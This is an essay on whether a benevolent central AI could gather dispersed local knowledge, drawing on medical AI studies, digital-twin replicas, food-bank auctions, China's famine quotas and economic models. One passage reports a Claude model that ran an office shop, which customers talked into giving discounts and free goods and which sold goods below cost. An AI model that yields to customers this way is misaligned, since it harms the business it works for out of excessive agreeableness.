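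People become overconfident when they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or well, and a shadow on the X-ray is three times as likely if she is ill than if she is well. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of illness at 75%. If the AI then flags the same shadow, he has learned nothing new. But if he treats the AI's flag as independent evidence, he multiplies the odds by three again and arrives at 90%.

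Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found the same mistake among 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary infection, then received either the result of a familiar dipstick test or an AI's prediction. The two signals were equally accurate, and the doctors knew how accurate they were. But they changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI. When they saw both signals, learning that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account only slightly weakened their reaction to the dipstick.

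Local knowledge can't explain why some doctors ignored the AI, because the patients were imaginary and every doctor had the same description of them. Huang and colleagues also found that the doctors who ignored the AI were similar to the others in how they practised and prescribed. People who reject an algorithm's advice may therefore have no particular reason to think it is wrong in that case.

Doctors can also trust an algorithm too much. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two experiments in which physicians saw an AI misclassify fictitious patients. The physicians had enough evidence to correct it but struggled to do so. In ordinary hospital work, trust seems to grow with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At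 first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change.

Large language models can read a whole case history, which makes them harder for doctors to beat. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which a doctor using such a model did not reliably do better than the model alone. Two of those trials used GPT-4, which is now old, but one from 2026 had a similar result. The GPT-4 trials used written cases, so the doctors knew nothing about the patient that the model couldn't read. Those trials test who reasons better from a file, but not the sceptics' claim about knowledge that never gets into it.

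People can also struggle with difficult cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested an AI whose advice was good overall but weaker in complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians who handled complex cases without the AI chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). A central AI that passed every hard case to a person would therefore sometimes pass it to someone who did not know the right answer either.

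With real patients, the person on the spot seems to keep more of an advantage. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), an AI called AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before they saw a doctor. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from the AI found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of diagnosis or the safety of treatment, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The doctors had more information, since they could examine the patients and read AMIE's interview. AMIE also ran on Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Still, one would expect local knowledge, such as whether a patient can get to the pharmacy, to make treatment plans more practical.

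A central AI may also have trouble knowing whether it has helped. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics advice from a large language model, which they could use to revise their plans. The health workers changed what they prescribed for more than half of their patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, so an AI that judged its own work from the notes would have counted it as a success. But doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement. The advice removed some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but it added tests for anaemia and urinary infection without significantly increasing the number of cases found.

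### What Indonesian villagers meant by "poor"

In the examples so far, everyone agreed on what counts as a good result. In an experiment on cash aid, villagers and the government had different ideas of who counted as poor. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of finding poor households in 640 Indonesian villages. In some villages, the government used a formula that estimated each household's spending from its possessions, such as a motorbike or a solid roof. In others, villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The rest combined the two methods.

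Researchers then checked the choices against what each household spent, counting people as poor if they lived on less than $2 a day at local prices. The villagers made mistakes about 3 percentage points more often than the formula did, a difference too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical aid programme. Village leaders do not seem to have caused the difference by steering money to their friends. The villagers' rankings matched how people rated themselves and one another better than they matched spending, so Alatas and colleagues concluded that the villagers had a different concept of poverty. People were also more satisfied when the village had made the choices.

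A widow might spend $2.10 a day because she is selling her goats one by one to buy rice, while her neighbour spends $1.90 but has three grown sons who would help him if he fell ill. If the formula worked perfectly, it would give the money to the neighbour. The villagers might give it to the widow, and the researchers would then record two mistakes, one for leaving out a poor man and another for including a woman who was not poor. A central AI with flawless data on spending would classify the two people the same way as the researchers would.

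The formula was slightly better than the neighbours at finding people who spent little, which is what it was designed to do, but the experiment doesn't show that the formula had more information than they did. If poverty means having nobody to turn to next year, the villagers may have been right about many of the households they supposedly got wrong. An AI could learn this broader idea of poverty by studying their rankings, and could even apply it in villages that had never held a meeting. It would then have to decide whether to adopt the villagers' standards, since a village can agree that an unpopular family deserves nothing. The aid in the experiment was also only about $3 per household, so we learn little about how honestly neighbours would rank one another if a year's income were at stake.

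### AI replicas of individuals

A benevolent AI would also need to know what each person wants. One way to avoid asking people about everything is to build replicas of them, often called digital twins. The builder gives a language model whatever is known about someone and instructs it to answer new questions as that person would. If good replicas were possible, a central AI could quickly consult one for each of the world's eight billion people.

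*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and opinions. The participants also answered survey questions twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answer both times. The current version, revised in 2026, uses the model Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the share of answers each method predicted correctly on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers withheld from each replica the answers it had to predict.

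| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Replica given only age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% |
| Replica given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these replicas was 92% as accurate as the participants themselves (72.8/79.5). Much of that accuracy required no knowledge of anyone in particular, since predicting the most common answer for everybody scores 75% on the same scale. The replica covered 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that baseline and the participants' own accuracy, or about two-thirds. This is still impressive, and most of it did not need a long interview. When the researchers deleted four-fifths of each transcript, the replica based on the interview still got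 67.1% right.

The replicas predicted people's choices poorly when money was involved. Participants played five games for real cash, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, replicas built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the average choice for everyone (0.28). The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The replicas' predictions were skewed towards whatever earned the most money. What people say about themselves in two hours apparently predicts their opinions much better than their actions.

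### The part of a person that replicas miss

Other teams have been less successful. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built replicas from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's actual answer, so predicting 6 for someone who chose 5 on a 7-point scale earned 0.833. The replicas averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for replicas given only basic facts such as age and income, and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629, because it is hard to be very far off on a short scale.

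Peng and colleagues also tested how well the replicas captured differences between people, by correlating real and predicted answers to each question. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. Accuracy was lower for people with less education and income, whom a benevolent ruler might most want to understand. The replicas' answers were also more favourable to technology than those of the people they modelled, for instance in accepting hiring by algorithm and rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. An AI that consulted such replicas about how much it should decide would get too favourable an answer.

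Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how replicas can score well and still miss the individual. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average for that question + person's general tendency + person's particular leaning + noise

Suppose people rate how much they like jazz from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. Ana answers 78. She rates most things 4 points higher than other people do, her lasting fondness for jazz adds 20, and her current good mood adds 4. A replica based only on the average will be 28 points off for Ana, but it may predict well across the whole population, since most people are closer to 50 than she is.

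Because some participants answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate the sources of the differences between people's answers. On a typical question, noise accounted for 38.8% of the differences, general tendencies for 6.4%, and lasting leanings on that particular question for 54.8%. The replicas recovered about a tenth of those particular leanings. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the replicas. One of the four was Twin-2K-500, for which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes an accuracy of 88% relative to people's own consistency. That figure is correct, but most of it came from knowing how people in general answer.

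A newer model might do better, since the replicas that Ahn and colleagues studied ran on models older than Opus 5.5. But in their tests, changing the model or describing the person in more detail made little difference, and training the models on people's actual answers made this part of the prediction worse. The kind of question mattered much more. For questions about government policy, the replicas recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points that came from particular leanings. For other questions, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7. This probably explains much of the difference from Park and colleagues' results, since a person's views on one political or social question are a good clue to their views on another. Knowing that Ana is a liberal nurse with two children helps little in guessing whether she likes jazz.

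### How much of it could be sent to the centre

People on the spot can pass on much of what they know if someone asks. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of their particular leaning, compared with a tenth for a replica that lacked that answer. Ana can easily report her taste in jazz, but her answer reveals little about her other tastes. The AI would therefore have to ask separately about most things that matter to her, and it would first have to think of the questions.

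Professionals can also pass on what they know to an AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 language models on difficult diagnoses, with and without comments from clinicians. With expert comments, 20 of the models ranked the correct diagnosis higher. But deliberately misleading comments led 17 to rank it lower and made all 21 less likely to put it in their top three. A central AI that relies on the person on the spot will therefore also take in that person's mistakes, unless it can tell good observations from bad ones without seeing the patient.

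The better bail judges may have relied largely on facts that a clerk could type into a form, and AMIE's plans might have been more practical if someone had told it what the patient could afford. The merchants' advantage with new products should shrink as sales figures come in, although newer products will keep arriving. These cases suggest a good central model could absorb most of the local knowledge that override studies have found so far. That may be partly because researchers can only study decisions whose results somebody records.

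The knowledge least likely to reach a central AI is the kind nobody knows to ask for, which Kirzner thought planners would miss. No study has measured how much of it there is. The old man with the denture would have told anyone who asked that his mouth hurt, but a care agency that delivers dinners has no obvious reason to ask about teeth.

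## Central allocation and prices compared

Studies of overrides look at one decision at a time, so they can't show how well a whole system works when many people want the same scarce things. Central planning and prices are both meant to solve that problem. The best real-world comparison probably comes from an American charity that has tried both.

### A charity that stopped assigning food

Feeding America collects surplus food from manufacturers and distributors and passes it on to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it decided centrally what each food bank got (Prendergast 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). The charity clearly wanted to help, so its mistakes are good evidence of what a benevolent central planner can get wrong through lack of knowledge.

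Food banks waited in a queue, ordered by how much food they had already received relative to their Goal Factor, which is roughly the number of poor people in their area. When a food bank reached the front, Feeding America offered it a truckload, and it had four to six hours to answer. It lost its place whether it accepted or refused. By the charity's own measure this was very fair, since a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor got 1.01% more food by weight.

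But the queue counted every pound of food equally, and Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks received. The rest came from other donors, and headquarters knew little about it. Headquarters offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when its warehouse was already full of them, and it might send milk to a food bank with no room left in its fridges. Headquarters suspected that some food banks were much better supplied than others, but it had no data to justify treating them differently.

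In 2005 Feeding America replaced the queue with auctions in an invented currency called shares. Each food bank gets shares in proportion to its Goal Factor and cannot exchange them for dollars, so a food bank with rich local donors can't use their money to outbid the others. Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food twice each working day, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. At midnight the charity redistributes the spent shares in proportion to Goal Factor. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200, however much it spent. Bids can also be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

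Many food bank directors disliked the idea. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors mainly feared that the details of a market would favour the strong. The committee that designed the system, which included Arnold and Prendergast, therefore added protections for small food banks. Sealed bids and at least two hours' notice stop a large food bank from having somebody watch the auction and bid at the last second. Small food banks can split a truckload, borrow shares without interest, or ask an employee of the charity to bid for them. They can also appeal to a fairness committee for more shares.

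By 2008 about 11% of winning bids used borrowed shares. When Prendergast wrote, no food bank had ever appealed to the committee, and food banks had handed over their bidding only while a director was on holiday. Arnold had become one of the system's strongest supporters.

### What the bids revealed

Once food banks could bid, a pound of cereal had the same price as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks already had so much produce from other donors that another truckload was worth almost nothing to them, so the low price doesn't mean that poor families dislike vegetables.

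Food banks with plenty of basic food spent their shares on small amounts of cereal and pasta, while those short of everything bought cheap food in bulk. The second group got 66% more cheap food than under the queue. Their supply of expensive food also rose by 10%, because the better-supplied food banks left some of their shares unspent, which kept prices down.

Much of the benefit came from temporary changes in what food banks needed. Leaving aside the unspent shares, food banks that bought mainly cheap food took 20% more of it over the whole period than an equal division would have given them. When Prendergast looked at two months at a time, whichever food banks were then buying mainly cheap food took 94% more. A careful survey of every food bank in 2005 would therefore have gone out of date quickly, as Hayek would have expected.

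Prendergast (2022) later estimated in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by collecting food from closer locations, and small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Food donations rose by over 100 million pounds, although other causes may have contributed. Prendergast had helped design the system he was evaluating, so an independent check is useful.

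### How much of the gain came from prices

The economist Sam Altmann provides such a check in *Choice by Design*. He inferred what food banks needed from their bids in 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017, then simulated how the same food banks would have fared under the old queue. When he gave more weight to food banks with more poor people to feed, the benefit, measured in tons of food a day, was 320 under the auctions and 215 under the queue. That is a gain of 49% over the queue. Altmann reports it as 32.7%, which is the 105-ton difference as a share of the auctions' 320 tons.

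He then changed the queue into the auction system one step at a time.

| Change | Gain in tons a day | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Offer each load to every food bank, not just about ten | 17 | 16% |
| Give each load to the highest bidder | 38 | 36% |
| Auction many loads together, not one at a time | 50 | 48% |

Auctioning loads together helps because food banks can see what else is available before they choose. Under the simulated queue, they were about three times as willing to accept whatever came, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. A central AI could give them much the same information by sending them all a list of the day's food. But Altmann could not simulate that system without bids, so part of the 48% may depend on them. If food banks could ask for food without giving anything up, they would also have a reason to exaggerate their needs, like the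 patients rating their toothache.

An AI connected to every warehouse's stock records might also learn much of what the bids revealed. Altmann estimates that changes in stocks account for 93% of the variation in bidding that his model could not otherwise explain. But he couldn't see the stocks either and inferred them from the bids, so his figure may include other things that changed what a food bank wanted, such as a driver being off sick.

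A benevolent centre that knows little can do more harm than good. Altmann simulated one that sent out food at random in proportion to need, and let a food bank refuse a load only when its stocks were higher than they had ever been under the auctions. This was worse than sending no food, because food banks have to collect and store what they accept. In 99.5% of the simulations, every food bank would have been better off if Feeding America had not existed. Even a crude right to refuse lets local people use some knowledge that the centre lacks.

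Altmann estimates that on average 88% of food banks were better off with the auctions than they would have been in the queue. Those that did worse seem mostly to have been willing to take almost anything the others had refused.

Feeding America is a partial counterexample to Boettke and Candela's claim about private property, because useful prices emerged among charities spending an invented currency. But farms and factories had already produced the food for ordinary markets, so the case doesn't show that such a currency could guide production. The currency also suits goods that keep arriving. More than a million pounds of food come in every day, so a food bank that is outbid today can save its shares for tomorrow, while a patient who needs a kidney might not live long enough to wait for another one.

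Feeding America also kept an important central role, deciding how much each area's need should count. Prendergast thinks the credit, the joint bidding and the other protections made the system acceptable enough to last, and he doesn't regard the result as a victory for markets as such.

### Grain quotas in China's famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959–61. The government controlled all food, and it had banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that after the government had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times what they estimate people needed to survive. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Death rates during the famine were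 higher in provinces that produced more food per head.

Meng and colleagues blame the government's system of grain collection, which fixed each region's quota in advance and took a larger share from productive regions. Officials often needed more than a year to establish the size of a harvest, so they based the quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier. Villages had to deliver the full quota even if the latest harvest had been poor.

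In a simple example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. In one year out of five, harvests are 20% smaller than normal. A planner who wants everyone to have the same amount on average sends the city 106 tons from region A and 29 tons from region B every year.

| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Left to eat | 144 | 141 | 134 |
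| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year region A goes hungry, although it grows the most food and there is enough to give each place 112 tons. Its harvest has fallen by 50 tons and region B's by only 34, but their quotas are the same as before. The planner is kind and nobody has lied to him, and people starve only because the quotas can't change with the harvest.

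To see whether this happened in China, Meng and colleagues estimated how much grain the government would have expected from each province between 1954 and 1964. Because official harvest figures from those years are unreliable, they estimated the actual harvests from the weather, the land and the size of the rural population. More people died where the harvest fell further short of the expected amount. The researchers calculate that the quotas' failure to adjust accounts for 32–43% of the famine's deaths, though they call this calculation crude.

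### Ignorance, lies and malice

False reports also contributed. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) found that local officials competed to exaggerate grain yields to please Mao. The centre also encouraged this kind of error. *Radical Target Setting and China’s Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) found that from 1958 the centre gave most counties impossibly high yield targets, and that higher targets led it to take too much grain.

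Meng and colleagues accept that exaggeration made things worse, but argue that it cannot by itself explain why productive regions suffered most, because a government that adjusted its quotas after the harvest would have discovered the shortfall and taken less. Political zeal doesn't explain the pattern either, since the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

Lying and inflexibility are hard to separate completely, because a fixed quota is partly a defence against lies. Local leaders could keep more grain by reporting a small harvest, or win favour by reporting a large one. A quota that did not depend on their latest report removed both incentives to lie, but it also discarded any true information in the report.

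The 32–43% of deaths can't all be attributed to honest ignorance either. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders of a possible famine, but they went on to collect more grain than the year before. Mao and his followers refused to believe reports of low production. The government also exported grain and protected the cities' rations. The estimate reflects the effect of quotas that didn't adjust, whether the leaders couldn't find out about the harvests or didn't want to know. Historians disagree about how to divide the blame. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall, 2012) discusses a revisionist view that blames Mao and the party leadership, not local officials or the weather.

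A benevolent AI would have heeded Peng's warning, and with satellite images it might not have needed it. Slow harvest measurement is one of the easier knowledge failures for modern technology to correct. But the system also left villagers with few legal options when the centre was wrong. They knew the harvest had failed, but they had no stores of their own, no market to buy from and no permission to leave. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when much of the dying was over. An AI that made a different mistake could cause similar harm if it had also removed people's own ways of coping.

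Prices might not have fed everyone during the famine. Meng and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's finding that in Bengal in 1943, many rural labourers starved partly because they couldn't afford food from regions that had some to spare. In a market, grain tends to go to people who can pay for it. Feeding America avoided this problem by giving food banks shares according to need.

### A simulated planner with a head start

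A simulation might be a cleaner test than a comparison of real planners and markets, which differ in many ways. In the benchmark by Fernández Salguero, a central planner and two kinds of market face the same 150 industries and the same shocks. The planner sees demand with an error of about 3% and uses input–output planning to work out how much each industry should produce. In the ordinary market, 140 firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The augmented market has smoother prices and extra emergency supplies. A scoring program combines eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, into a single loss.

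Over ten simulated economies, the average loss was 0.102 for the planner, 0.307 for the ordinary market and 0.268 for the augmented one. The planner also did better in a hundred further economies, and a program that searched for shocks that would defeat it found none. However, Fernández Salguero himself gives several reasons not to rely on these results.

One reason is that the planner knows the full table of inputs, while the market's firms neither use it nor buy any inputs. Another is that the planner supplies every industry, while the program assigns the market's 140 firms to the 150 industries at random, leaving about 59 empty on average (150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59). In the typical economy he examined, 61 industries (40.7%) were empty, and no firm could enter them however high the price rose.

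The scoring also favors the planner. The program always counts the planner's rights violations as zero, so the planner can't lose points for them. It also requires the planner, but not the markets, to meet at least 94% of demand for essential goods where capacity allows, and unmet essential demand is one of the most heavily weighted harms. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner failed to meet 8% of essential demand and the ordinary market failed to meet 78%, which mainly shows that having a rule about essentials helps.

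The benchmark also contains an accounting mistake. It compares the planner's total output with what final users want, as if they could receive all of it. In the earlier example of coal and steel, industry had to produce 100 tonnes of coal for households to get 60.

The simulation's most serious flaw as a test of the knowledge problem is that the planner receives an average of each region's hidden local information, with some error. This gives the planner much of what Hayek thought a centre could not collect. The simulation also has no new products, since innovation appears only as a penalty in the score. Fernández Salguero concludes that the benchmark is a prototype for better tests and doesn't show that planning is superior. Its calculations are reliable, but they would have been weak evidence about the dispute even if the market had won.

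### AI managers and AI bidders

Rohit Krishnan's *Why Coase needs Hayek* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026) reports an experiment that compared central allocation with a market among AI agents. Krishnan wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tried three ways of doing them. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a hub split each task among three workers, then criticised and revised the result. In the third, three models bid for each task. A judge assessed the winner's answer, another model could try if that answer failed, and each model built up a reputation.

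| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |
| Bidding market | 7.2 | $1.34 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and did slightly worse. The hub did best on a coding task that split neatly into parts, but the single model did better on the other coding tasks, probably because it could work with the whole program at once. Most of the market's coding work went to GPT-5.2, and 4 of its 15 coding runs had no taker. The market did much better at reasoning, averaging 7.1, compared with 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub.

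Fifteen tasks are too few to show that markets beat managers. On one probability problem, only the market found the right answer, 10/33. If a right answer scored 10 and a wrong one 0, that one problem would change an arrangement's average by 10/15, or about 0.67 points, which is more than the difference between the market and the hub.

Prices also don't seem to have caused the market's success. Krishnan says the models are bad at judging their own abilities, so their bids contained little useful information. The market helped mainly by letting a different model try when the first failed. A hub could do the same if its designer told it to send failed tasks to another model. The large difference in cost is more convincing, since splitting a task, checking the parts and putting them together take extra work.

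The experiment tests coordination more than it tests Hayek's argument, because the agents had no private knowledge of particular people or places. Krishnan expects markets to become more useful as agents build up different memories and experience. An experiment with such agents would test Hayek's argument better, especially if each agent worked for a different owner and had a reason to conceal what it knew.

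### Shops run by an AI

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it had to deal with local facts and with customers who wanted something from it. The model could search for suppliers, set prices and talk to customers. One customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for a drink that staff could take free from a nearby fridge, but the model kept selling the drink at that price. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

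Customers had more success asking for favours, and talked the AI into giving them discount codes and even free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. In a second trial later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped the losses, although people could still persuade them to make bad deals.

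These were single trials with models that newer ones have surpassed, so they are weak evidence of what a much more capable AI would do. They do illustrate two problems that are easy to confuse. A customer told the AI about the free drinks, but it failed to act on this information. With the discounts, it acted too readily on what people told it, and its tendency to accommodate them made it easier to exploit.

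## Dividing decisions between the centre and the people on the spot

The most common reply to Hayek is that a wise central AI would keep a few decisions and leave the rest to the people on the spot. Feeding America does this when it decides how much weight to give each area's need and lets the food banks choose their own food. This answers much of the sceptics' objection about dispersed knowledge, but the AI would still have to work out which decisions to keep. People would also have to trust it to stay out of the others, because few will put effort into a choice that someone else may take away.

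### Setting a price or giving an order

Suppose a central AI wants a factory to filter soot out of its smoke. It could order the factory to remove a fixed amount, or pay a fixed price per tonne and let the factory decide how much to remove. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which works better. If the AI knew everything about costs and benefits, it could get the same result either way, because every quantity has a matching price. Setting the right price also takes as much information as setting the right quantity. The tin users in Hayek's example needed to know very little, but no central planner had to set the price of tin.

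The difference arises because the AI doesn't know the factory's exact costs. Suppose it expects the cost of removing one more tonne a day to rise by $2 with each tonne, reaching $10 at five tonnes. The real cost will be $2 higher or lower, with equal probability, and only the factory will find out which. Five tonnes is the AI's best guess, because at that point the benefit of one more tonne is also $10. If the AI pays the factory $10 a tonne instead of ordering five tonnes, the factory will remove six when its costs are low and four when they are high.

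Whether this flexibility helps depends on how quickly the benefit of extra cleaning falls. The table shows the ideal number of tonnes if the benefit falls by $1 per tonne and if it falls by $4.

| | Order | Price | Ideal if benefit falls by $1 | Ideal if benefit falls by $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low costs | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.33 |
| High costs | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 4.67 |

The price comes closer to the ideal when the benefit falls slowly, and the order comes closer when it falls fast. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price is

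*σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²)

where *σ*² is the variance of the cost shock that the centre can't see, *C*″ is how fast the cost of an extra tonne rises, and *B*″ is how fast its benefit changes, which is a negative number because the benefit falls. Here *σ*² is 4 and *C*″ is 2, so the price is better by $0.50 a day if *B*″ is −1 and worse by $1 a day if *B*″ is −4. Either way, the price gains $1 on average by getting more cleaning done when it is cheap. The swings in the amount of soot cost $0.50 if the benefit falls slowly and $2 if it falls fast.

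Orders work best when the benefit changes abruptly at some threshold. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply aircraft would waste money, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few flights and end in disaster. The safeguards in the ten-state example may be similar. If one escaped germ is enough to start a pandemic, an enforcer would do better to forbid carelessness in laboratories than to tax it, because a tax would leave uncertain how many laboratories were still careless.

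Weitzman thought cautious planners who were unsure of the curves would often prefer giving orders to setting prices, because setting a price can turn out much worse. He also pointed out that companies rarely use prices to run their internal affairs, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it in a limited way and given up. A wise centre might therefore give more orders than most economists would expect.

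The case for prices is stronger with many producers whose costs vary independently. Suppose ten small factories replace the one large one, and each faces its own $2 shock. Some will do more than expected and others less, so the total stays close to five tonnes. Even with the steep benefit, the price is now $0.80 a day better than separate orders, whereas with one factory it was $1 worse. So if an AI's goal depends on the total, and it deals with many people who each know their own costs, it has a good reason to let them choose.

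An AI could also send better messages than the two that Weitzman compared. He left out more complicated instructions because he assumed they would take too much work to draw up and understand. In the case where the benefit falls by $1 with each tonne, the AI could offer a price that falls with it, from about $10 at the fifth tonne to $9 at the sixth. The factory would then remove 5.67 tonnes when its costs were low and 4.33 when they were high, which is the ideal amount each time. The AI would need to know only the benefits, not the factory's costs.

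Speed might also help. Weitzman noted that his comparison stops mattering if the centre can keep adjusting its instructions and producers respond at once. A fast AI could keep adjusting its instructions, but a factory that has to build a new filter couldn't respond at once. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, consider quotas that firms can trade over time. Firms then set today's price based on the price they expect later, so a government that wants the greatest net benefit can use later quotas to get the best result in every period. This works well for a benevolent AI, provided firms trust what it will do next year.

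### When the centre can overrule people

An AI could keep the right to make every decision and still leave most choices to others. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. A boss who knows little about a case will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate suggests, for fear of picking something worse, so the subordinate has real authority even though the boss keeps formal authority.

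The trouble is that the boss may learn enough to overrule the subordinate, who then has less reason to learn anything. Suppose a head teacher could spend her evenings finding out how best to use a grant for her school. Her favourite plan would be worth *b* to her. The AI has a probability *E* of finding out about the plans itself, and the plan it likes best is worth on average a fraction *β* of *b* to her. If the AI can overrule her, her research matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so it is worth

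(1 − *E*)*b*

If she has the last word, she can use her own plan whenever she finds it, and otherwise fall back on any suggestion from the AI. Her research is then worth

(1 − *βE*)*b*

which is more whenever *β* is below 1.

To see how much this matters, let *b* be 10 and *β* be 0.4. Suppose that each extra unit of value from research raises her chance of finding her plan by ten percentage points, and that the AI values its favourite plan at 10 and hers at 8.

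| AI's chance of being informed | Who has the last word | Head teacher's chance of being informed | Average result, as the AI values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | AI | 50% | 7.0 |
| 50% | Head teacher | 80% | 7.4 |
| 90% | AI | 10% | 9.1 |
| 90% | Head teacher | 64% | 8.4 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the model. A moderately informed AI does better by letting the head teacher decide, because she then learns much more. If the AI is very well informed, it does better by keeping the decision, though she then almost stops looking for information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café managers have a similar reason to make less effort when headquarters owns their shops. In Aghion and Tirole's model, though, the centre always knows whether it is informed. A real AI might be confident and wrong about the school, and by then the head teacher might know too little to notice.

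A kinder AI doesn't solve this. If its favourite plan would suit the head teacher as well as her own would, *β* is 1 and her research is worth only (1 − *E*)*b* even when she has the last word. She can expect the AI to choose well for her, so she has little reason to do the research. Mill expected people to become passive under a good despot, and this is one way it could happen without anybody forbidding them to think. The model leaves out the satisfaction of working things out yourself, which might lead some people to do the research anyway.

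Human bosses often leave people alone because they have no time to interfere. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss can benefit from having too many subordinates to supervise, because subordinates show more initiative when she can't check everything. An AI with time for everybody would have to choose not to interfere, perhaps by not collecting data on how schools spend their grants. It couldn't do this everywhere, because such data might reveal a danger it had to prevent.

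Letting subordinates make the final decision might also improve the information the AI receives. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's will withhold information that would help her overrule him. In the model, a subordinate who makes the final decision always gains from telling the boss more, as long as doing so takes no time or effort, because he can use a good suggestion and ignore a bad one.

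### Two towns and one holiday

Coordination is a common reason for keeping decisions at the centre. Suppose two neighbouring towns must each decide when the school summer holiday begins. Only the people of each town know which date suits them, but many teachers and families have ties to both, so it helps if the dates are close. If *θ*₁ is the first town's ideal date, *d*₁ its actual date and *d*₂ the other town's date, its loss is

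(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

where *δ* measures how much coordination matters. The second town's loss has the same form.

This model is adapted from *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008), with towns in place of company divisions. It assumes a benevolent centre that wants the best total result for both towns. Alonso and colleagues found that local control is still better, however much coordination matters (however large *δ* is), if each town gives its own losses between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight and its neighbour's losses the rest. Local control is also better for more selfish towns if *δ* is small enough.

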